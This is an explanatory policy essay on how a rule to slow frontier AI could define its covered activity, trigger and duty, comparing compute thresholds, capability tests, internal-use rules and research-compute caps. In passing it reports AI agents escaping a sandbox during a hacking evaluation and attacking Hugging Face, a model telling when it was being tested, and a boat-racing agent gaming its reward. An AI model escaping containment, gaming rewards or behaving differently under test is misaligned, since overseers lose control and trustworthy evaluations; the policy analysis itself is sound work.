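# Which activities a rule to pace AI should cover: training, the onset of capabilities, and deployment

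## What pacing means and the stages at which a rule could apply

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance, without necessarily stopping that progress. These systems, called frontier models, are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Supporters of pacing worry most about automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that lead to better AI systems. If each generation helps build the next, in a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. Many supporters also worry about models that make it easier to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, because defenses take time to prepare.

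Support for pacing AI grew quickly during 2026, but agreement on what to slow has not kept up. Training a larger model, letting AI agents run experiments, using a new model inside the company that developed it, and selling it to the public are different activities. A limit on one can leave the others unrestricted, so whoever writes a pacing rule has to choose which to cover.

### The July 2026 letter

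On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reported the early count of signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later put the count at over 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the text.

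*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints in full an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They want the option of a slowdown but don't ask for one now.

What should be paced also changes within those few paragraphs. The request concerns automated AI development, but the sentence before it is about pacing "frontier-wide progress," which is broader because a company can also advance the frontier with human researchers and more chips. OpenAI's endorsement refers to the rate of AI advancement in general. Individual signatories' views vary even more. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts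 as viemccoy signed but opposed stopping. The letter doesn't specify a speed, a level of capability, an event that would start the slowdown, or who would decide that the event had occurred.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on extinction risk from AI, complained that the statement's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security incidents or a future in which machines displace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let people with different fears sign the same statement.

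That is a reasonable defense of a petition but a poor basis for a statute. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) wrote that when the term is left undefined, opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. He expects politicians to try pacing soon, and he thinks that without a worked-out version they will choose blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning the deployment of new models.

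### Four definitions, and what they reach

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. This covers models that never leave the company that built them and excludes everything below the chosen level. The definition doesn't specify which activities to restrict, but the post gives four options: halting improvements to frontier models, fixing how companies divide their computing power, restricting which models may assist AI research (for instance through a waiting period after training), and capping the risk each company may create.

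In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as running frontier research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The definition doesn't depend on capability level or on whether people or machines do the research. Parrack excludes deployment because, by his estimate, the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, so it could slow its research and still deploy far more AI than China.

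Leicht describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, going faster when security and resilience are keeping up and slower when institutions are falling behind. He describes three ways to do this, which he would combine in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into development, safety gates require companies to meet a standard before developing further, and speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. He also separates pacing from safety legislation, because someone can want strict safety standards without wanting slower progress, or the reverse. For example, a pure speed limit would allow a company to build a hazardous model if it did so slowly enough.

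Under IFP's proposal, officials would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. Incentives would apply only if a company crossed a threshold, and would push computing power and staff out of that activity and into serving users, building applications or making automated research safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay by Fist and Khan from the same institute, uses "pacing" more broadly to mean somehow slowing progress toward fully automated AI research. IFP leaves open whether to pick out activities by their speed or by the kind of capability they develop.

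Three imagined cases show how far apart the definitions are.

| Would the definition reach it? | AI Futures Project | Parrack | Leicht | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers train a much larger model | Yes, above the capability level | Yes | Yes, if progress is too fast | No |
| AI agents speed up a company's experiments | Only through the models that result | Yes | Yes, if progress is too fast | Yes, above a threshold |
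| A company releases a model it has already built | No | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for biological risk. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does harm through the people who get access to it, and slower research doesn't reduce the risk from a model that already exists. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that holding models back longer before public release "isn't pacing," because capabilities keep growing in the meantime. Amodei's version of pacing does include delayed release. In a September 2026 essay, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarizes in *AI Pacing Agreements*, he called on companies to take the time to align, test and safeguard their most capable models before deploying them or using them to train successors. ChinaTalk's usage is more precise, but a government that adopted it would still need a separate rule for release.

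### From training run to open weights

Before the main training run, a company's researchers try out designs and data in many smaller experiments. In the main run, called pretraining, the company feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Pretraining occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. It is a natural stage to apply a rule because inspectors can count the arithmetic operations involved, known as training compute. However, nobody knows at this stage exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

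Post-training turns that predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Developers show the model good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Models can gain important abilities at this stage, so a rule that covered only pretraining would miss them. Companies can interrupt this stage. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, according to Holland & Knight.

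During training, the company saves checkpoints, versions of the unfinished model that its staff can test. Testing checkpoints is the earliest practical way to detect capability onset, the first point at which a properly tested model can do some specified thing. Proper testing is demanding because testers have to find the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. A company that tests rarely or with little effort will discover onset late. A rule could require tests at set intervals, or forbid further training after a particular result.

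Testing can itself be dangerous. The incident that led to OpenAI's pause happened during an evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped their sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be sealed. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model. A rule that took effect at release would not yet have applied to that model.

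Passing a test may also be weak evidence that a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, Astra, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

Internal use often starts before release, and sometimes replaces it. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, which can complete the self-improvement loop without any customer involved. IFP also warns that if a company's private models pull far ahead of the public ones, the company could gain an outsized advantage economically, or in hacking or persuasion. A rule could cover all internal use or only use in AI research. Either way, inspectors would need access inside the company.

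A company can release a model to different degrees. In a limited release, it gives access to selected customers or researchers, and can withdraw that access if something goes wrong. In a general release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a programming interface. The company still holds the weights, so it can watch for misuse, block users or switch the model off. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the model, run it and retrain it to drop its safeguards. A rule on the developer can therefore do little good after publication. Capabilities can also spread without publication, since rivals can imitate a model by training on its outputs.

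These stages overlap in practice. A company may still be post-training a model it already sells while using an unreleased version to help build its successor. This overlap may tempt companies to relabel their activities to avoid a rule that starts at a particular stage. If duties begin at "internal use," for example, a company has a reason to say that a model several hundred employees rely on is still in testing.

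### Activity, trigger and duty

Arguments about where a pacing rule should apply often conflate three separate choices. The covered activity is the conduct the rule governs, such as training a model or using it for research. The trigger is the measurable fact that brings that conduct under the rule. The duty is what the company must then do or stop doing.

In one scenario from the AI Futures Project, the activity is a frontier company's use of its computing power, and the trigger is the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. The duty is to devote at least 70 percent of that computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research whose results the company publishes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, keeps the activity but changes the trigger and the duty. Its estimates assume a start in January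 2027, whatever the models can do by then, and a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power that goes to improving capabilities. A date is much easier to verify than a milestone in automation, and a rule tied to a date takes effect whether or not the danger has arrived.

A rule's trigger, which determines when the rule applies, is different from the duty it imposes. Legislators can use a training-compute threshold only to decide which companies must file a report, leaving them free to train models as large as they like, but people often mistake such a threshold for a ceiling on training. The trigger and the duty can also sit at different stages. A test on a checkpoint might show that a model can help design a pathogen, and the resulting duty might be to stop training, to restrict the model to a few vetted staff, or only to withhold it from the public. All three rules respond to the onset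 of the capability, but only the first directly stops the model from getting more capable.

The definitions of pacing differ in which of these choices they make. Parrack names an activity (frontier research) and a duty (to run it more slowly), but no trigger. IFP gives the structure of a trigger but leaves the number to later analysis. IFP's duty is soft, because it uses incentives to move resources elsewhere and doesn't forbid anything.

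### Where matters stand in December 2026

No binding law yet sets a pace for frontier AI development, and existing commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four measures: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to ensure problems get fixed. The one-page text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law, but it contains no penalties.

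Trump called the accord "morally binding." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On December 3 the companies agreed to have a safety team and an auditor by December 31, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

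The accord covers both training and deployment, but its duties are to monitor, audit and repair, and no level of capability triggers further ones. A company could therefore comply fully without slowing down.

Companies can slow down alone, as OpenAI briefly did, though each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to gain ground. Slowing down together carries legal risk in the United States, where Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Amodei has since set out five elements he wants in legislation, and thezvi discusses them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

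## How a hazard is turned into a regulated activity

Drafters can choose an activity, a trigger and a duty more easily if they start from the harm they want to prevent and work backward. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) recommend roughly this order. They suggest starting with the harm, then designing the intervention, and then choosing the actor to regulate, who could be anyone from a chipmaker to a chatbot user.

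Drafters of a pacing rule work in five steps. They name the harm, trace the chain of events that leads to it, find the last link a regulator can still control, choose something observable to stand for that link, and write the rule. A highway speed limit follows the same steps. The harm is death and injury from crashes, which happen when people drive dangerously. After a crash it's too late to intervene, so the last controllable link is how people drive. How dangerously someone drives is hard to measure, so the law uses speed as a proxy and sets a limit of 55 miles per hour.

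Finding the last controllable link takes judgment. Regulators who act late in the chain can aim precisely, because by then it's clearer who is doing something dangerous. Acting early also affects many harmless activities, and Curl and Rozenshtein list this bluntness among seven factors that should shape a law. Another factor is which party can most easily prevent the harm, since one AI company may be able to fix a problem that millions of users couldn't. But waiting for the last link is risky if the harm is irreversible. The AI Futures Project points out that reviewing accidents afterward doesn't work when a single failure could be final, so a cautious drafter would act earlier to leave some margin.

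The next step is to choose something observable, which lawyers call a proxy, and many rules go wrong here. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares bad legal proxies to a well-known failure in AI training. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would have to race well to score. The agent instead drove in tight circles collecting the same bonuses, crashed into other boats, and never finished the race. Companies can similarly satisfy a badly chosen legal proxy while defeating the rule's purpose.

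AI rules often rely on a proxy for another proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from LawAI, explains that training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for the risk it poses. Of the three, compute is the least directly related to harm, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

### What makes a good definition

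In early 2025, a California working group on frontier AI drafted a report listing three considerations for choosing a threshold: when officials can determine whether a model meets it, how well they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of LawAI suggested four more in *Scoping and Definitions Comments*: how closely the measure tracks the risk, how hard it is to circumvent, whether companies can tell in advance if the rule will apply to them, and whether the measure will stay accurate or at least be easy to update.

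No measure does well on all four. Training compute is clear and fairly hard to fake, although *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a frontier model without crossing the compute threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model. Capability tests are more closely tied to the danger and should stay useful for longer, but it's harder to define what they measure. Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests to make up for its limitations. Their recommendation fits the results of *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), in which 166 experts disagreed about what compute thresholds are good for but widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

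IFP has five criteria of its own, which apply to a whole intervention and not only its definition. The intervention should target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and it should impose little burden or be useful even if automated research and its dangers turn out to be unlikely. It also shouldn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

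The criteria about cautious companies and misuse directly affect how a rule should define the activity it covers. If a duty begins when a company discovers a dangerous ability in its own model, the company that tests most thoroughly will probably discover it first and have to slow down while a careless rival carries on. A vague definition gives officials discretion that they can use to punish a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project thinks that limits based on assessed risk would be ideal if governments ran them well, but concedes that governments could abuse them more easily than a limit on computing power that applies equally to every frontier company.

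IFP wrote its criteria with automated research in mind, and they fit biology less well. A rule delaying the release of models that could help someone build a pathogen would slow the spread of AI by design, so it would do badly on one of IFP's criteria even if it worked perfectly.

### Covering too much or too little

A rule is over-inclusive if it restricts conduct that its purpose gives no reason to restrict, and under-inclusive if it leaves out conduct that it should cover. Most workable rules are both. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour restricts some people who would drive safely at 60 and allows others to drive dangerously at 50, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Drafters therefore have to consider how large these errors are and whether they will grow.

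In 2011, Nevada became the first US state to regulate driverless cars, but its law was over-inclusive. The legislature defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself without a person's active intervention. Many ordinary new cars already had features such as automatic collision avoidance, which briefly takes over the controls. These cars were technically subject to demanding requirements meant only for fully driverless cars, and the legislature had to repeal and replace the law. A pacing rule could fail in the same way if it defined automated AI research as any use of AI to write code for an AI system, because it would then cover a student who uses a chatbot to debug a homework assignment.

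The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had the opposite flaw. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then pursued missiles that would enter an orbital path but hit their targets before completing a full circle. The treaty didn't cover these missiles because an object isn't "in orbit" until it has gone around once. The Soviets agreed to a better-worded ban only in 1979.

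Some AI rules already have a similar gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes rules that define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so the main transparency reports are due only when outsiders get access. Under that definition, a company could let an unreleased model run its entire research program without deploying it.

Other definitions start out accurate but become less so. In 1991, US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government kept raising the threshold, which reached 85 billion in 2000. By then, raising it further no longer helped, because anyone could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still used the measure until 2006.

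California legislators tried to anticipate this kind of change in SB 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Powerful models would therefore have stayed covered even if training became more efficient. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance provision and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The cost minimum would have spared harmless models that became cheap to train, which the May version could have covered, but it would also have exempted dangerous ones.

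Arnold and Bernardo say that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They recommend reviews on a predictable schedule and a purpose clause that states which models the law is meant to cover. With that clause, an agency can change a threshold without extending the law to something unrelated. The European Commission can itself amend the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, while California's current frontier AI law, SB 53, requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

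US federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. They can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it banned the sale to China of chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with an earlier export rule. That was quick by government standards, but the ban still came a year after the original rule.

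### Matching the rule to the risk

Even a precise definition does little good if it applies to the wrong part of the industry. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (felipecalerof) argues that a rule should act on the layer where the risk arises, whether that is computing infrastructure, AI research, training or deployment. A moratorium on new data centers acts on infrastructure, so it would slow dangerous research, but also everyday uses of weaker models and scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A flat tax on everything AI models produce acts on deployment. Calero thinks it would do little about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because that danger depends more on how capable models are than on how widely people use them.

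In Calero's view, the best instrument depends on how the harm grows. If damage jumps once some quantity passes a threshold, a cap is better because it directly keeps the quantity below that threshold. If each additional unit does slightly more damage, a tax is better because it discourages the least valuable uses and lets the others continue. Losing control of a powerful model would be a sudden harm, while mass unemployment would probably build up as businesses put more AI to work. Calero would therefore cap the computing power each company uses for research, with a progressive tax below the cap to give society time to adapt. For unemployment, Calero proposes a separate tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability.

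Caps and taxes both have drawbacks. A cap has to be set at some level, and nobody knows at what level of capability a sudden harm would occur. Calero proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow, so that tests can detect a dangerous one as it emerges. With a tax, officials have to guess what rate would keep research or training below a given size, and the tax becomes less effective as AI gets more valuable and companies are willing to pay more. Calero also notes that taxes work poorly if those willing to pay the most are also the most dangerous. This could well be true of automated AI research, because the companies closest to recursive self-improvement may expect the largest payoff from it.

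Matching rules to layers is harder when one capability contributes to several hazards. A model that writes excellent software can run AI experiments inside the company that built it, help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and put programmers out of work. The first depends on research, the hacking on who has access, and the unemployment on how much businesses use the model. Some of the damage could be sudden and some could take years.

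No single layer or instrument suits every hazard, so regulators would have to trace each one separately. One test result could then trigger several duties, such as a limit on research use and a security check before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that regulators could set one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, and require an audit when any of them is crossed. Several thresholds mean more work for regulators and companies, but a single one would be too strict for some hazards or too lax for others.

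Calero's own proposal has this problem. It treats catastrophic misuse, like misalignment, as a reason to cap research. A cap could delay a model that can help someone build a weapon, but it wouldn't control who uses the model afterward.

### Models or companies

A hazard can come from several models used together. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Using them together could create serious risks that a rule assessing each model separately could miss.

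Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that frontier AI law should mainly cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample statute would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the business. But a drug that has shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, so regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense.

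Covering the company has several advantages. The law can deal with dangers that have little to do with a model's properties, such as poor protection of valuable algorithms or a failure to vet employees who might sabotage safety systems. It can also avoid defining a "new" model, which is difficult because companies constantly fine-tune and combine the ones they have. A covered developer could instead report regularly on major new capabilities it has found in any of its systems. If dangerous properties determined whether the law applied, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A spending trigger avoids that problem, although a company that is already covered might still avoid looking if a discovery would lead to tougher duties.

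The most obvious objection is that a company could split itself up and divide its spending among the pieces. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few frontier developers. Accounting may be a bigger problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave substantial parts of their work uncounted if the rules include only the final training process or exclude discarded attempts. This could affect a spending trigger as much as it does a compute threshold.

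Arnold and Bernardo, writing a few months before Ball and Ramakrishnan, preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones for the time being. They think the special challenges of advanced models come from the models, not from their developers, who vary considerably. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then hide it from the government. A legislature could combine the two approaches, for example by covering a whole company once it has trained one model above a compute threshold.

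Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously and admit they have no very good answer to it. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, many of the developers who have them will be too small for the law to cover. This matters most for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set the compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at one-thousandth of its general threshold. A developer could cross that lower threshold while spending far less than $1 billion.

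A spending trigger is therefore better suited to automated AI research at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford, than to biological uplift. Even there, the trigger would only determine when a pacing law applies, and the law would still need to specify what the companies it covers must do.

### Two hazards, step by step

Observers disagree about what harm, if any, automated AI research poses. *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some expect automation to speed up AI progress and make it harder for people to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A drafter should therefore name loss of control as the harm, because a rule that named automation itself would also restrict ordinary programming tools.

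The table applies the five steps to both hazards, with one possible rule for each.

| Step | Uncontrolled automated AI research | Biological uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | AI improves faster than people can check it, and they lose control | Someone makes and releases a pathogen with a model's help |
| Trace the chain | A company trains a capable model, has it do AI research, and uses the results to build a stronger model | A model becomes able to help, a malicious person gets access, gets past any safeguards and makes the pathogen |
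| Find the last controllable link | The company lets the model do AI research | The company gives people access or fails to protect the weights |
| Choose something observable | Records of the model's activity, and the date its training ended | Tests of how much the model helps people, and checks on who can reach it |
| Write the rule | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | Only vetted staff may use the model until its safeguards pass an outside test, and the company must secure the weights throughout |

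The nine-month waiting period is the AI Futures Project's best guess. To enforce it, auditors would have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research, and a company might try to pass off research as product development. The starting date could also cause disputes. A company that keeps fine-tuning an old model may claim that training ended long ago, which brings back the problem of deciding when a model is new.

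This first hazard can cause harm without anyone outside the company doing anything, so a rule that applied only from release would come too late, as it would have for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Biological uplift usually requires a person who wants to cause harm, and that person could be an ordinary user, a thief or an insider. Holding back a release stops the user but not an employee who already has access or a spy who copies the weights, so the duty to secure the model has to begin once it has the dangerous ability. Calero warns that spending more time near dangerous capabilities gives thieves more opportunity to steal the weights, so long delays also add risk. Governments can also act at a later step, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but then they are regulating laboratories and their suppliers, not AI companies.

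The wording of the test also affects which people the rule protects against. The dangers listed in Biden's order included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological and other weapons. A rule based on that phrase alone would leave out a model that gives little help to amateurs but a great deal to a trained biologist.

IFP worries about automated research partly because faster progress would leave less time to develop vaccines and other defenses against new biological threats. Limiting the use of AI in research could provide some of that time, but only for abilities that models don't have yet. According to IFP, available models can already design working viral genomes, so for that ability governments have to rely on controlling access and building defenses.

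## Training runs and research computing power as the boundary

Legislators who want to single out frontier models usually start with training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance because it must secure thousands of specialized chips well before a large run. Chips are also easier to track than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it is technically feasible for inspectors to measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that frontier chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage over anyone who needs them.

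People disagree about how well an outsider could check what a data center is doing. An opinion column, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, objects that a data center training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more hopeful, arguing that engineers could make some claims provable, for example that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Researchers are still developing and piloting the tools for this, so for now outsiders can count chips but need the company's records to learn what the chips are doing.

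### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, the training compute of a language model is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only those active parameters count.

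Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

That is more than twice the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. It is less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's revoked 2023 executive order. To reach 10^26 with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 830 billion active parameters.

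Both thresholds only trigger other duties. Training compute can matter even where no law mentions a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from LawAI, describes how courts and regulators might use it under existing law as a proxy for a system's risk.

### What the count misses

Some methods make a model more capable but add very little to its training compute. They weaken the compute threshold to different degrees, and drafters can fix only some of the problems they cause.

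Fine-tuning is the easiest case to deal with. Training the example model on another billion tokens of specialized data adds about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or one part in 20,000 of the original total. That can be enough to remove safeguards or improve a particular skill. A rule can keep a fine-tuned frontier model covered by adding later modifications to the original total, as California's SB 53 does. Compute is a poor guide to narrow skills, which is why Biden's order had a lower threshold for biological models.

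Distillation makes training compute an even less reliable measure of a model's ability. A developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, and the new model's training total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that American labs' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese labs, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. If so, two models can be much closer in ability than their training totals suggest. Adding the stronger model's compute to the total would be fair in principle, but a rival who copies a model usually doesn't know that figure. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, among other defenses. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around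 the safeguards.

A rule misses reinforcement learning only if it counts pretraining alone. Counting all training compute helps, but the total still doesn't reliably rank models by capability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model more than one spent on pretraining. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to count, because much of it goes into letting the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use, and because the six-operations rule no longer applies.

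No amendment to a training threshold can make it cover the computation spent running a model after training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a user who has the example model reason for a billion tokens about one problem spends 4 × 10^20 operations. That is a huge amount for one question but only one part in 60,000 of the training compute. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a government or company that can afford to run many copies for a long time. The threshold still identifies the company that trained the model, but it is a poor measure of what a rich user can do with the model.

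Better algorithms are the biggest problem for a computing threshold over time, because they reduce the computing power needed for every later model. Software efficiency may be improving about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 2.4 × 10^24 operations after one year, well below the EU's line. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, is a real example. It trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens) and competed with leading models that had used far more.

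Regulators who want to cover only the frontier should raise the compute threshold as companies train larger models. If they instead want to cover a fixed dangerous ability, they should lower it, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year.

Training compute is still a reasonable way to find the handful of companies that a pacing law should cover, but capping it would not reliably limit what their models can do.

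### Research computing power as the covered activity

Algorithms improve because companies run experiments, and experiments need chips too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model based on this. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If experiments drive algorithmic progress, and both computing power and time horizons have been growing at constant rates, then halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. The model excludes by assumption the scenario many supporters of pacing fear most, a software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up without needing more chips.

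A threshold on training runs covers little of a company's AI research. According to felipecalerof, the final training run uses only about 10 percent of a company's research compute, although that figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes to experiments, data generation and other development work. A company that couldn't start a large run could still use that remaining compute to learn how to make its next one better.

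Larsen and Dean propose to cover the whole research effort. Under their November 2026 plan, a company would log every job on its chips, including details such as the type of work, the user and the hours. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more per hour. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to making models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. A cap would come only after that, and it would shift computing power out of capabilities research.

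The proposal illustrates this with a company's accounts before and after a shift.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research includes training models, running experiments, preparing data, and using AI agents to help with any of these. Some of the computing power that serves customers also contributes to research, because the company trains on the results. The accounts list that portion separately.

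Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more durable regime. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

The disclosures could be useful without the cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule needs them, including waiting periods and approval before training runs, because a company can break any of these rules on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors would have to confirm that the jobs they can see are what the company says they are, and that the company has no undisclosed chips. Finding hidden chips is probably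 harder, since a company can leave a data center out of its logs.

### Caps, floors and taxes

The August 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project instead sets minimums of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also produce capability gains equivalent to another 5 percent. The combined 10 percent is still stricter than the 15 percent cap.

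Requiring a minimum share of computing power to go to customers creates a loophole. A friendly outside firm could use the model to generate training data, or to attempt and grade thousands of tasks, and then pass the results back to the developer. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders or training on their customers' data. A minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause, because companies couldn't train frontier models. They could still stockpile data before the rule took effect, and human researchers could continue finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

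Calero's proposal would tax each company's research compute up to a yearly cap and, as a backstop, limit individual training runs. The backstop would prevent a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous run. It would also have an effect sooner than the tax and cap, because slower research takes time to result in weaker models. And it would make cheating harder, because a single large run is harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments are. Companies could earn a larger allowance with an approved safety case, a structured argument that they can manage faster progress safely.

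The proposals also differ in what they measure. Calero would add up operations, including those in failed runs, because a measure based on chip-hours is easier to game. Larsen and Dean use chip-hours but adjust them for chip quality. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total compute. But this wouldn't catch a company that labels research as serving customers, so auditors would still need to look at individual jobs.

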